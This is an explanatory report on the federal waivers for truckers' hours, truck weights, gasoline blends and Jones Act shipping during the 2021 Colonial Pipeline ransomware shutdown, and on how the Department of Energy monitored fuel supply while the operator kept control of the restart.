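# Federal fuel-supply waivers during the 2021 Colonial Pipeline outage

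## The shutdown and who could decide what

Colonial Pipeline is the largest pipeline for refined fuel in the United States. It carries gasoline, diesel, jet fuel and heating oil from Gulf Coast refineries through the South and up the East Coast to New York Harbor. On 7 May 2021 its operator, Colonial Pipeline Company, discovered that criminals had attacked its computers with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company shut down the whole pipeline and began to restart it on 12 May. In the meantime many filling stations in the Southeast ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill up.

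During the shutdown, federal agencies tracked where fuel was running low and issued waivers, which are temporary releases from legal requirements. The federal government did not run the pipeline or order the company to restart it. The waivers covered truckers' working hours, the blends of gasoline that stations may sell in warm months, and the ships that may carry cargo between US ports. They changed what truckers, fuel suppliers and shipping companies could do, but left decisions about the pipeline to its operator. This approach is called consequence management, and it aims to reduce harm to others rather than to repair or take command of the system that failed. A government would face the same choice between managing the consequences and intervening directly if a privately controlled AI system caused a crisis.

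### The pipeline and its customers

Colonial Pipeline's *Frequently Asked Questions* put the system's traffic at 2.5 million barrels per day (b/d), or more than 100 million US gallons, and its share of East Coast fuel consumption at about 45 per cent. The network has roughly 5,500 miles of pipe between Houston, Texas, and Linden, New Jersey. Two main lines run from the Gulf Coast to Greensboro, North Carolina. Line 1 carries gasoline, and Line 2 carries diesel, jet fuel and heating oil. According to Colonial Pipeline, storage tanks at Greensboro hold the fuel for local delivery or shipment north. From there, Line 3 continues to New York Harbor and Line 4 to central Maryland. Smaller branches, which the company calls laterals, serve places off the main route.

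A refinery makes gasoline, and a shipper, the company that owns the fuel in transit, books space on a pipeline. The pipeline delivers the fuel to a terminal, a depot of storage tanks, where trucks load it and take it to filling stations. Of these stages, Colonial owns only the pipeline. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), its chief executive told senators that the company collects fuel from 29 refineries and delivers it to about 260 points in 13 states and Washington, DC, but owns none of the fuel, the refineries or the stations. When the pipeline stopped, the fuel still existed and other companies still owned it, and those companies were the ones a waiver could help.

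The options for replacing Colonial's fuel depended on the region. According to *Cyberattack halts fuel movement on Colonial petroleum pipeline* (2021), a bulletin from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA), no refinery between Alabama and the mid-Atlantic makes substantial quantities of transport fuel, so the Southeast relies mainly on pipelines. One other line, the Products (SE) Pipeline, formerly called Plantation, follows a similar route. Its capacity of 720,000 b/d is less than a third of Colonial's, and the EIA had earlier found that both lines typically ran at or near full capacity. Ports such as Savannah and Charleston could take only limited cargoes by sea. The Northeast had its own refineries and could import fuel from Europe and Canada. Its gasoline stocks before the outage were about 1 per cent above their five-year average, while stocks in the Lower Atlantic states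 were 9 per cent below theirs. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm told a White House briefing on 11 May that the outage affected about 70 per cent of supplies in the Carolinas, Tennessee, Georgia and southern Virginia.

### Why the company stopped the flow

Blount's testimony of 8 June 2021 is the fullest company account of the shutdown. Just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on the information technology (IT) network, which holds the company's business systems. The employee told the control centre supervisor, who ordered a halt. Staff began closing the lines at about 5:55 a.m. and confirmed by 6:10 that the entire system was down. The supervisor did not need approval from the chief executive or a regulator, because everyone at Colonial has "stop work authority", a standing right to halt operations that seem unsafe.

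Blount said Colonial shut down the pipeline to contain the malicious software. Colonial controls the pipeline from a separate operational technology (OT) network, and nobody knew that morning whether the software could spread there or had already done so. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022) records that Blount, under questioning, said even a one per cent chance of a compromised OT system made the shutdown worthwhile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021), the operators disconnected the IT network from the OT network, which effectively shut down the pipeline.

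A reporter at the time suggested that Colonial shut the pipeline because the attack had left it unable to bill its customers. Later evidence fits the company's version better, though it cannot exclude a commercial motive on the first morning. Argus Media's *Colonial says pipeline restart underway* (2021) reported that the company restarted without its systems for taking shippers' bookings, scheduling batches and tracking inventory. Blount told the senators that seven finance systems were coming back only that week, a month after the attack. Colonial was evidently prepared to move fuel with much of its office software still broken. The shutdown was a precaution against the attackers reaching the OT network, and by June Mandiant, the security firm Colonial had hired, had found no evidence that they had.

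Some fuel still moved during the outage because staff could run parts of the system by hand. By the evening of 11 May the company had delivered about 967,000 barrels since the shutdown. It would normally have carried around 11 million in those four and a half days, so manual operation maintained less than a tenth of the usual flow. Blount said the operations team discussed running the whole system by hand but concluded that repairing the critical IT systems would be quicker. Many of the people who once ran such pipelines manually have retired.

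### From shutdown to normal flow

Colonial Pipeline's *Media Statement Update* gives the company's account of events in dated bulletins. Most of the government's account comes from White House briefings and the list of federal actions in the Department of Energy's *Colonial Pipeline Cyber Incident*.

| May 2021 | Colonial | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 7 | Shuts all lines by 6:10 a.m. and calls the FBI within hours | The White House convenes an interagency group that night |
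| Sat 8 | Announces that the attack involves ransomware | President Biden directs a government-wide response |
| Sun 9 | Reopens some laterals; the four main lines stay down | The Transportation Department waives limits on driving hours for fuel truckers |
| Mon 10 | Runs Line 4 by hand while stocks last; aims to restore most service by the end of the week | The Energy Department studies possible shortages and ways to move fuel |
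| Tue 11 | Reports taking in 2 million barrels from refineries, ready for the restart | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues its first gasoline waiver |
| | | The Maritime Administration starts a survey of US tankers |
| | | The Federal Railroad Administration asks railways what fuel they could carry |
| | | The pipeline safety regulator has by now relaxed its staffing rules for Colonial |
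| | | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) stands ready to set delivery priorities |
| Wed 12 | Begins the restart at about 5 p.m. | EPA has by midday extended its relief to 12 states and Washington, DC |
| | | The Transportation Department clears the way for heavier fuel trucks on federal highways in ten states |
| | | The Department of Homeland Security grants the first of two Jones Act waivers that night, letting a foreign ship carry fuel between US ports |
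| Thu 13 | Reports the whole system restarted and deliveries under way to every market | Biden says the measures will stay until full service returns |
| Mon 17 | Reports normal flow | |

The main lines were shut down for about five and a half days, except for manual operation of Line 4, but the disruption lasted longer. Fuel moves through a pipeline at around five miles per hour, or 120 miles a day, and the EIA warned that some markets might have to rely on stored fuel for several days after the restart. Colonial had kept the lines under pressure, which made the restart faster, but it had little experience restarting the whole system. A leak in Alabama had closed Line 1 for 12 days in September 2016, but the entire system had never stopped before, except for a couple of hours at the turn of the year 2000.

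Because of this lag, the waivers still had a purpose after the company decided to restart the pipeline. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021) of 12 May, a few hours before the restart, Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg said that shortages could still arise while the pipeline was coming back, which was one reason the agencies had started early.

### Who held the restart decision

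The White House described the division of responsibilities on 10 May, the Monday after the shutdown. In *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (White House, 2021), Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, the president's homeland security adviser, said, "Colonial is responsible for safely returning the pipeline to service." The federal role, she said, was to analyse how the shutdown affected fuel deliveries and to identify ways of easing any shortfall. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber matters, added that the company had not asked for federal cyber support. When a reporter asked whether that made it harder for the government to respond, Neuberger replied that Colonial considered its own resources and private consultants adequate, and that the government was standing by. She also left the decision about paying the ransom to the company.

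A day later Granholm relayed the company's timetable to reporters. The chief executive had said that Colonial would be in a position to make the full restart decision by close of business on 12 May. When a reporter asked Buttigieg on 12 May whether the problem would be over by the end of the week, he said he would defer to the company's announcements. Colonial began the restart at about 5 p.m. that day.

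Officials had a motive to distance themselves from the restart and from blame for any delay, and they were unlikely to disclose private pressure at a press briefing, but Colonial also described the restart as its own decision. On 9 May the company said it would bring the full system back "only when we believe it is safe to do so", and in compliance with federal regulations. In his prepared testimony, Blount thanked the agencies for their help and mentioned no order from any of them. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates pipeline safety, was in touch with the company to review its plans, so federal rules did affect how Colonial restarted, but no official at these briefings claimed to decide when it would.

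### The interagency group and its lead

On 11 May, the White House (2021) listed the members of the response group: the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense, Transportation and the Treasury, together with FERC, EPA and the White House budget office. The group's task was to assess the effects on fuel supply and weigh policy options.

The Energy Department led the federal response because the incident threatened energy supplies and a 2015 law had made it the lead federal agency for energy-sector security. A national plan for cyber incidents provides for a Unified Coordination Group in serious cases, but the government did not form one because the attack hit only one company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Colonial Pipeline* (2021). The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), not the Energy Department, had legal authority over pipeline security.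 Nextgov's *Energy Department Leading White House Interagency Response to Pipeline Attack* (2021) noted that officials did not name TSA when they described the response team on 10 May.

As the lead agency, the Energy Department relayed information more than it directed other agencies. Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk led several calls a day with Colonial's senior executives, and Blount attended a briefing at 5 p.m. every day while other agencies listened in. Blount called this single "conduit" extremely valuable to managers who were already stretched, and recommended that Congress designate one point of contact for future attacks. Colonial had obvious reasons to prefer one sympathetic contact to a dozen regulators, but the arrangement also helped with the waivers, because the company could report on the market directly to the agencies deciding which rules to relax.

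On 13 May a reporter asked Biden how the administration would hold companies accountable for their cybersecurity. According to the White House transcript, Biden answered that he could not dictate what private companies do in that field. He was talking about security practices, not the restart, but he still understated the government's powers. TSA had been able to regulate pipeline security for about two decades but had chosen to rely on voluntary guidelines. It issued its first mandatory directive to pipeline companies on 27 May.

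### What a waiver can and cannot do

A waiver lifts a legal restriction but does not require anyone to act. A trucking company can use one to keep its drivers on the road longer, but the waiver does not provide more drivers or trucks. On 12 May, EPA Administrator Michael Regan said the gasoline waiver would help with the shortages but would not resolve the supply situation on its own.

An agency can waive a rule only if a statute allows it, and it usually must also find that circumstances justify the waiver. Before relaxing its gasoline standards, EPA had to conclude with the Energy Department that "extreme and unusual fuel supply circumstances" existed and that a short waiver served the public interest. Homeland Security asked companies seeking a Jones Act waiver to show that US ships could not carry the particular cargo. Waivers are limited in place and duration because the rules they suspend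 protect the public, such as EPA's standards for clean air and the trucking rules for road safety. A federal waiver may also have no effect until a state acts. The federal government cleared ten states to allow heavier trucks on federal highways, but those states still had to issue the permits under their own procedures.

Physical capacity also limited what the government could do. Asked on 11 May about moving fuel by rail, Granholm said the right rail cars might not be available and there might not be suitable deep-water ports for extra tankers. She said the administration had therefore focused mostly on trucks, but that "the pipe is the best way to go".

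## Supply monitoring by the Department of Energy

Before relaxing a rule, federal officials needed to know how long the fuel already in the region would last and how long the pipeline would stay shut. The Department of Energy had the staff and data to estimate how long the fuel would last, but it relied on Colonial for the restart date.

### Who gathered the information

Much of the work fell to the Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER), which handles emergencies, and the Energy Information Administration, the department's statistical agency. The Department of Energy's *Cyber Incident Response* gives CESER the formal duties of acting for the department as the federal agency responsible for risks to the energy sector and running Emergency Support Function #12, the energy part of the federal disaster response. The Energy Information Administration collects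 figures on fuel stocks, production and imports. The White House asked both offices to analyse the likely effects of the shutdown and the options for reducing them, including moving fuel by truck or ship, according to its fact sheet of 11 May 2021, *The Biden-Harris Administration Has Launched an All-of-Government Effort*.

CESER had no confirmed head at the time. Senator Jim Risch, a Republican, complained in a 10 May press release carried by Publicnow (2021) that the administration had not nominated one. The vacancy may have mattered little, because Deputy Secretary David Turk led the daily calls with Colonial's executives. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm* (2021), Granholm said the calls began at the weekend. The calls let the department update other agencies on Colonial's progress and tell Colonial what help was available.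 The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, dealt separately with Colonial on the criminal investigation and the computer forensics, according to Breaking Defense's *Pipeline CEO Defends Company's Cyber Info Sharing* (2021).

The department also had sources outside the company. At the White House briefing of 10 May, Sherwood-Randall said EIA was contacting state and local agencies to assess supply. Granholm's team spoke to several governors' offices on 10 and 11 May, and the administration asked fuel retailers what they were seeing. The department also held calls with oil, gas and electricity companies, but mainly to warn them about the ransomware.

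### Stocks and days of cover

On 30 April, a week before the attack, New England and the Central Atlantic states held 40.8 million barrels of gasoline and the Lower Atlantic states held 23.8 million, according to EIA, for an East Coast total of 64.6 million. The International Energy Agency's *Colonial pipeline outage in the United States underscores risks to energy supplies* put the total at 64 million barrels, or about 20 days of normal demand, which implies that the East Coast normally used about 3.2 million barrels a day.

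Stocks of diesel and heating oil could last more than a month. Jet fuel had been the most vulnerable fuel in past pipeline outages, with less than two weeks' supply, but the pandemic had reduced flying. Gasoline was therefore the main concern, although some airports ran short of jet fuel and airlines had already diverted flights.

The East Coast had 20 days of gasoline supply and the outage lasted less than six, but the 20 days was an average for the whole coast from Maine to Florida, and supply was lower closer to the pipeline. National supply was 26.5 days in the week to 7 May, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Retail Gasoline Price Breaches $3.00 For the First Time Since 2014* (2021). The head of Tank Tiger, a storage broker, told S&P Global that most terminals along the pipeline should have at least 10 to 15 days of supply. He said some might hold less because the market was "backwardated",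 meaning that fuel for immediate delivery cost more than fuel for later delivery, which discourages companies from storing it. The broker's figure was an estimate, and because these figures come from different sources, they are not strictly comparable.

CISA's *Colonial Pipeline Suffered Ransomware Attack* (2021), a situation report from the evening of 10 May, describes Colonial as Nashville's only source of fuel then, because a lock closure on the Cumberland River had restricted barges. Raleigh, Hampton Roads in Virginia and southwestern Georgia depended largely on the pipeline. The East Coast stock figures did not cover Nashville, because EIA counts Tennessee as part of the Midwest.

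### Other routes into the region

The IEA and EIA also published figures for the routes that might replace some of Colonial's 2.5 million b/d.

| Alternative | Size | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Products (SE) Pipeline | About 720,000 b/d | Already at or near capacity |
| Barges and tankers to the southern Atlantic coast | About 800,000 b/d | Ships sailing between US ports must comply with the Jones Act |
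| East Coast refineries | About 800,000 b/d | Less than 15 per cent of the region's gasoline and diesel demand, even at full output |
| Cargoes from Europe | Too small to replace the pipeline | At least 10 days at sea |

The table lists total capacity, and spare capacity was much smaller. CISA judged in its report that the Products (SE) line could probably carry little more than usual. European cargoes ordered on the day of the attack would have arrived after Colonial restarted.

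A longer shutdown would have reduced fuel production as well as deliveries. Gulf Coast refiners send 25 to 30 per cent of their output through Colonial and the Products (SE) line, and the IEA reported that several had already cut production because they could not ship their fuel. In commentary that Fuels Market News (2021) reprinted, EIA later said that the closure kept Gulf Coast refiners from raising production to meet East Coast demand, while stations and terminals that normally relied on the pipeline ran short.

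### Weekly totals and empty stations

EIA publishes its main stock figures on Wednesdays, showing stocks as of the previous Friday. This five-day delay ordinarily does little harm, but in May 2021 it meant that agencies issued nearly all the waivers before any official stock figure could show the effects of the outage.

| Published | Stocks as of | Waivers issued before that day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | 30 April | None |
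| 12 May | 7 May, the morning of the shutdown | Longer driving hours; first gasoline waivers; state waivers for heavier trucks in North Carolina and Georgia |
| 19 May | 14 May | The above, federal clearance for heavier trucks in ten states, and both Jones Act waivers |

EIA's monthly forecast came out on 11 May, but S&P Global (2021) reported that the agency had completed it before the outage.

When the figures arrived, they showed only a modest fall in gasoline stocks. S&P Global reported East Coast stocks of 60.36 million barrels on 21 May, up 340,000 in a week, which puts them at about 60 million on 14 May, two days after the restart began. That was 7 per cent below the level of 30 April, and part of the fall may have come before the shutdown. Yet *Colonial Pipeline Hack Highlights Growing Energy Security Risks* (Pyziur and Pugliaresi, 2021) reports that more than 16,000 filling stations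 had no gasoline at the peak of the crisis.

Pyziur and Pugliaresi, of the Energy Policy Research Foundation, blame hoarding for the large-scale shortages. Drivers who fill up early can empty a station's tanks faster than trucks replenish them, even when the nearest terminal has fuel. A regional fuel total does not show this, nor does it show which terminals are low or how quickly trucks are reaching stations. Granholm described the problem accurately on 11 May when she said the country had gasoline but had to get it to the right places.

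The weekly series was also misleading about when the disruption peaked. On 21 May, four days after Colonial reported normal flow, East Coast stocks were 11.2 per cent below their five-year average, the widest gap since January 2013. One likely reason is that fuel moves slowly through the pipeline. Gasoline takes 18 to 21 days to get from Pasadena, Texas, to Linden, New Jersey, according to OPIS's *Colonial Pipeline Shutdown Analysis* (2021).

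Private firms reported on supply faster than EIA. OPIS, which reports fuel prices, noted on Monday 17 May that supply problems persisted in the Southeast, two days before EIA published its first figures from the outage. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, flew a helicopter over the storage tanks in New York Harbor on a Monday during the disruption and estimated that gasoline there had fallen by 0.1 per cent since the previous Thursday. This estimate was nearly live, but it covered only one harbour at the far end of the line, where the shortage was mildest.

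On 11 May Granholm spoke to the governors of North Carolina and Virginia. *Granholm cautions against fuel hoarding* (Clark, 2021) cites a department spokesman as saying that these states had the most stations without fuel. The department was therefore following station outages by state in some form eight days before the weekly stock figures reflected the disruption.

### The statement of 10 May

Sherwood-Randall told reporters at the White House briefing on 10 May, "Right now, there is not a supply shortage." Asked about gasoline prices, she said there were no supply disruptions and that EIA was analysing whether there might be any.

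The official line changed that evening. Lefebvre and Geller (2021), in *Colonial Pipeline starts limited shipments amid fears of fuel shortages*, quoted a new statement from the press secretary, Jen Psaki, that the White House was "monitoring supply shortages in parts of the Southeast". They also cited a Bloomberg report that Blount had privately warned state officials of possible shortages. The next afternoon Granholm spoke of a "supply crunch" but denied there was a gasoline shortage.

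Sherwood-Randall's statement was defensible if "supply" meant the fuel in storage, but within hours it was out of date as a guide to whether drivers in the Southeast could fill up. She did limit it to "right now" and said the government was preparing for several contingencies. Officials also had good reason to avoid words that might prompt more drivers to buy fuel.

The department's private forecast was more pessimistic. In a situation report stamped 8:19 p.m. on 10 May, CISA relayed the Energy Department's view that a shutdown lasting beyond 12 May would have widespread effects on fuel supply in the Southeast and Central Atlantic. CISA restricted the report to partner organisations and the industry, so the public did not learn that date from it. The forecast is weak evidence that officials were hiding bad news at midday, because EIA was still working on its analysis then and the forecast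 may have come later.

Colonial was not due to decide on a restart until the end of 12 May, and Granholm expected the flow to take a few more days to recover. Even if Colonial kept to its schedule, fuel would still be short after the date on which the department expected widespread effects. This was a strong argument for issuing waivers before the shortages appeared in the statistics.

Federal officials also relied heavily on Colonial for information about the restart. CISA's report on the evening of 10 May described the timeline for full restoration as unknown, although Colonial had announced that day that it hoped to restore most service by the end of the week. Sherwood-Randall's assurance that the pipeline was undamaged and could return fairly quickly also came from Colonial. The company's estimate proved sound. Had it been too optimistic, the calls might have given officials early warning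 of a delay, but officials had no public estimate of their own to compare it with.

### From monitoring to waivers

Supply monitoring had little to do with the first waiver, because the stopped pipeline was reason enough to give truckers more flexibility. The Transportation Department relaxed truckers' hours on Sunday 9 May after its own evaluation, a day before Sherwood-Randall said EIA's analysis was still under way. *Pipeline hack roils U.S. energy* (Vasquez, 2021) quoted a White House official who said the interagency group was planning for a number of scenarios.

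The law gave the Energy Department a formal say in the gasoline waivers (EPA, 2021). EPA's *May 2021 Fuel Waiver Concerning the Colonial Pipeline Shutdown* (2021), which Regan signed at 7:50 a.m. on 11 May, states that EPA and the department had been monitoring supply and that EPA reached its conclusion "with DOE's concurrence". EPA needed that agreement to issue the waiver.

The letter gives no stock level, days of supply or count of empty stations, which makes the two agencies' reasoning hard to check. The waiver covered Washington, DC, and parts of Maryland, Pennsylvania and Virginia, but of these, Granholm named only Virginia among the worst-affected states that afternoon. According to the White House fact sheet, EPA was ready to cover other states when they asked, which suggests that governors' requests influenced which areas were covered at least as much as federal data did.

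On 28 May, eleven days after Colonial reported normal flow, EPA's *May 28, 2021, Third Fuel Waiver Concerning Conventional and Reformulated Gasoline* (2021) repeated the sentences about monitoring and concurrence almost word for word. The letter does not cite the weekly figures, which by then showed East Coast stocks unusually low for the season and could have supported the decision.

The Energy Department only advised on Jones Act shipping waivers, which the Department of Homeland Security decides. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas approved the first waiver after consulting the Departments of Transportation, Energy and Defense, according to OE Digital's *U.S. Grants Jones Act Waiver to Company to Ease Fuel Supply Shortages*. For the second, the Department of Homeland Security (2021) said that he had consulted "interagency partners". It is unclear how much the Energy Department's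 advice influenced either decision. On the afternoon of 11 May, Mayorkas told reporters that the need for a foreign ship was "not necessarily yet confirmed", but he approved the first waiver the following night.

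## Longer hours and heavier loads for fuel trucks

The first waiver came on 9 May, when the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the Transportation Department agency that regulates trucking safety, suspended most of its rules for drivers delivering fuel to the affected states. Over the next three days, several states and the department also took steps to allow heavier loads. Even together, these measures could not come close to replacing the pipeline's deliveries.

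### The declaration of 9 May

A trucker may normally drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working window, according to FreightWaves' *More than ⅔ of states granted HOS waiver for hauling fertilizer*. The window includes time spent loading or waiting in line, and a new one starts only after 10 consecutive hours off duty. Federal rules also set weekly limits.

FMCSA lifted these limits under 49 CFR 390.23, a regulation that automatically suspends trucking safety rules when the president, a governor or FMCSA declares an emergency. The suspension covers only carriers and drivers giving "direct assistance" to the relief effort. FMCSA had done the same for fuel deliveries in 26 states and Washington, DC, after Tropical Storm Harvey in 2017, according to the trade magazine Work Truck.

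FMCSA's *Regional Emergency Declaration Under 49 CFR § 390.23* (No. 2021-002, 2021) covered Washington, DC, and 17 states. These were the five Gulf Coast states, every Atlantic coast state from Georgia to New York, and Arkansas, Tennessee, Kentucky and Pennsylvania. The declaration applied to trucks bringing in gasoline, diesel, jet fuel and other refined products. It also covered ethanol, which suppliers blend into gasoline, according to *Questions and Answers on Colonial Pipeline Emergency* (FMCSA and Federal Highway Administration, 2021).

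The Transportation Department presented the measure as an exemption from hours-of-service rules, but FMCSA suspended Parts 390 to 399 of its regulations, which also cover drivers' qualifications, vehicle equipment, and inspection and repair. As worded, the declaration also suspended the ban in Part 392 on driving while too tired or ill to do so safely.

Other protections stayed in force, including limits on the size and weight of trucks. Drivers still needed a commercial licence and were subject to drug and alcohol testing, and their employers still had to carry insurance and follow hazardous-materials rules. FMCSA excluded from the relief any company or driver it had already ordered out of service.

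The relief ended when a driver took on unrelated cargo or the employer sent the driver elsewhere to begin ordinary work, although the driver could first return home with an empty truck. After 14 hours of combined emergency and ordinary work, a driver had to take a ten-hour break before returning to ordinary work. The declaration set no daily limit on hours for drivers who stayed on emergency deliveries. It was due to expire on 8 June, or earlier if the emergency ended.

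### Amendments and the June extension

FMCSA widened the area twice within three days, adding West Virginia on 11 May and Connecticut on 12 May. Both amendments are titled *Amended Regional Emergency Declaration Under 49 CFR § 390.23* (2021), and neither changed the terms for drivers.

On 4 June, 18 days after Colonial reported normal flow, the agency extended the relief until 18 June in Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Georgia, Kentucky, Mississippi, North Carolina, South Carolina, Tennessee and Texas. This brought the exemption in these ten states to 40 days, for a shutdown that lasted less than six. FMCSA's *Extension and Modification of the Amended Regional Emergency Declaration 2021-002* (2021) justifies the extension by stating that emergency conditions "have not abated". Low East Coast gasoline stocks in late May lend this some support, but FMCSA cited no figures.

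The extension also restored several of the suspended rules. Companies could no longer let fatigued drivers drive, and had to give ten consecutive hours off to any driver who asked for immediate rest. Drivers again had to record their working hours. The extension also reinstated the bans on texting or using a hand-held phone while driving, and on driving a truck likely to break down or cause an accident. A company whose driver had a serious enough crash while using the exemption had to report it to FMCSA within 24 hours.

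Officials seem to have adapted these conditions from the agency's pandemic exemption, as one clause of the extension refers to relief efforts "related to COVID-19". The conditions were therefore probably not a response to anything that happened on the roads in May. If officials already had the pandemic text, they could have used the same safeguards on 9 May.

### Permits for heavier loads

FMCSA let drivers work longer hours but did not change weight limits, so drivers still needed a state's permission to carry heavier loads. Several states gave this permission for their own roads through emergency declarations between 10 and 12 May. Some issued permits for particular routes after checking that the bridges could bear the extra weight. According to FMCSA and FHWA, some also let fuel trucks bypass weigh and inspection stations. This saved time but removed a safety check while trucks were heavier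 and drivers were working longer.

Allowing heavier trucks on interstate highways was harder, because federal law limits truck weights there and allows few exceptions. One exception, 23 U.S.C. 127(i), lets a state permit overweight trucks carrying relief supplies for 120 days after the president declares a major disaster in that state. It covers divisible loads, meaning cargo, such as fuel, that a company could split between several trucks.

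In a notice dated 11 May, the US Department of Transportation said that it and the White House had determined that ten states could use earlier major disaster declarations to permit overweight fuel loads (USDOT, 2021). The president had not declared the pipeline shutdown a major disaster, but these states were still within 120 days of an earlier declaration. They were Alabama, Georgia, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, New Jersey, North Carolina, Tennessee and Virginia. Their authority would expire on dates ranging from 4 June (Maryland) to 7 September (Virginia).

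This was a resourceful reading of the law, but it meant that past disasters determined which states could benefit. The list left out South Carolina, which Granholm described as one of the worst-affected states, but included New Jersey, which had better access to refineries and imports. A fuel truck could therefore run overweight on an interstate in North Carolina, if the state issued a permit, but not in South Carolina.

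### How much fuel trucks could move

The two federal notices on weight contain no figures in pounds or gallons. In typical round numbers, a road tanker carries 9,000 gallons of gasoline at 6.2 pounds a gallon, or 55,800 pounds. That leaves about 24,000 pounds for the truck and trailer under the usual interstate limit of 80,000 pounds.

Colonial's normal daily flow, about 105 million gallons, would fill about 11,700 of these tankers, or about eight a minute around the clock.

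Matching the pipeline takes more trucks as the distance grows. A 1,000-mile journey at an average of 50 miles per hour means 40 hours of driving for the round trip. At the ordinary 11 hours a day, that is about 3.6 days, and matching the pipeline would take some 42,000 trucks, each with its own driver. If every driver drove 16 hours a day, it would still take about 29,000 trucks, without allowing for loading and unloading time.

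The waivers could make more difference to local deliveries. If a driver needs three hours to load at a terminal, reach a filling station, unload and return, a 14-hour window allows four deliveries, while a 16-hour day, the limit FMCSA set in its 2026 waivers, allows five, an increase of 25 per cent. The gain depends heavily on trip length. If each delivery takes three and a half hours, the driver completes four in either case.

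Extra weight helps less predictably, because a truck can carry more fuel only if its tank has room. Each additional 1,000 pounds allows about 160 more gallons of gasoline, so a permit for 10,000 extra pounds, a figure chosen for illustration, would allow 1,600 more gallons, or 18 per cent more per trip. But the 9,000-gallon tank in this example is already full of gasoline at the ordinary limit. Diesel is heavier, at about 7.1 pounds a gallon, so the same truck reaches the weight limit with only 7,900 gallons. A permit would let the driver fill the tank and deliver roughly a seventh more. Heavier loads may therefore have increased diesel deliveries more than gasoline deliveries, although gasoline was the fuel that ran short.

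| Local deliveries of gasoline by one driver | Trips a day | Gallons per trip | Gallons a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limits | 4 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Longer hours | 5 | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| Longer hours and heavier loads, with a larger tank | 5 | 10,600 | 53,000 |

Even in the most favourable case, the waivers increase what one driver can deliver by less than half, but that could matter in a panic. Delivering one full load to each of the roughly 16,000 stations without gasoline at the peak would have taken 144 million gallons, less than a day and a half of the pipeline's normal flow. If 4,000 drivers had each made one extra delivery a day, they could have supplied that amount in four days, provided the terminals had the fuel.

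That condition was one of several limits that neither waiver changed. Longer hours don't help at an empty terminal, and driving to a more distant one uses up the extra time. Terminals also have a fixed number of loading bays, so extra trips can lengthen the queues. The hours waiver did help drivers delayed by queues, because a driver who had lost three hours waiting to load could still finish the delivery.

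The supply of drivers was also fixed in the short run. A driver needs special endorsements on a commercial licence to haul gasoline in a tanker, and FMCSA kept the licensing rules in place. Fuel companies could ask their existing drivers to work longer, but they could not borrow general freight drivers who lacked the endorsements. If two drivers already kept a truck running around the clock, longer shifts could not add to its hours. Buttigieg said on 12 May that early feedback suggested the hours waiver was having some effect, but he did not say how many extra trips or gallons it had produced.

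### Fatigue and the safeguards

Longer shifts make driver fatigue more likely, and these drivers were hauling flammable liquid. But when FMCSA reviewed its emergency rules after the pandemic, it acknowledged in *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions* (2023) that it had no specific quantitative evidence that past exemptions had made the roads less safe. The National Propane Gas Association and a group representing independent truckers both pointed to this lack of evidence. A heating-fuel trade group asked the agency to check pandemic records for a rise in fatigue-related incidents before changing the rules, but FMCSA replied that the data were too limited for such an analysis.

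FMCSA relied on the general link between long hours, lost sleep and crashes. That link is a sound reason for caution, but it does not show how many crashes, if any, the Colonial exemption caused. The agency did not make crash reporting a condition of the exemption until 4 June, after the worst weeks of the fuel shortage. Anyone studying those weeks would have to work out which drivers in the ordinary crash records had been using the exemption.

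In *Federal Motor Carrier Administration Issues Temporary Hours of Service Exemption* (2021), USDOT promised to work with states and the industry to monitor drivers' hours and conditions throughout the exemption. FMCSA's declaration the same day undercut that promise by suspending all of Part 395, which contains both the limits on working hours and the duty to log them. Many companies probably kept logs anyway, but for almost four weeks the federal rules did not require it.

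Later waivers show that a regulator can allow longer days and still limit the build-up of fatigue. In December 2025, Pennsylvania relaxed its hours rules for fuel deliveries but barred drivers who had reached 70 hours in seven days or 80 in eight, according to the Pennsylvania Motor Truck Association's *PennDOT FMCSA Issue Temporary HOS Waivers for Bulk Fuel Transport*. The 2021 declaration had no such limit.

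### Emergency relief since 2023

FMCSA narrowed the automatic relief with a rule that took effect on 12 December 2023. A regional emergency declaration by a governor or the agency now suspends only the limits on driving and working hours, for only 14 days. The agency had concluded that these limits were the main constraint on drivers in an emergency, and it had no evidence that drivers needed relief from the other regulations. A presidential emergency declaration still suspends all of Parts 390 to 399 for up to 30 days.

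| Relief | Hours limits | Ban on driving while fatigued | Duty to log hours | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of 9 May 2021 | Lifted | Lifted | Lifted | 30 days |
| Extension of 4 June 2021 | Lifted | In force | In force | 14 days |
| Automatic regional relief since December 2023 | Lifted | In force | In force | 14 days, unless FMCSA extends it |

FMCSA had proposed five days, but 22 commenters objected, and it adopted the 14 days that the American Trucking Associations suggested. It also tightened the definition of an emergency, saying governors had applied the old one too broadly. One governor had exempted all interstate freight in December to help bring in toys for Christmas, and another had exempted gasoline shipments to encourage travel after the pandemic. Shortages caused by market forces no longer qualify unless they immediately threaten human life. A cyberattack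 can still qualify because the definition includes man-made events.

Under the new rule, automatic relief declared on 9 May 2021 would have ended on 23 May, six days after the pipeline returned to normal flow. FMCSA could have extended it or chosen a longer period from the start. FMCSA used the narrower form of relief in December 2025, when a pipeline break, a refinery shutdown and winter storms disrupted heating-fuel supplies in the Midwest. That declaration lifted only the limits on driving time, according to the FMCSA notice extending the relief in 2026.

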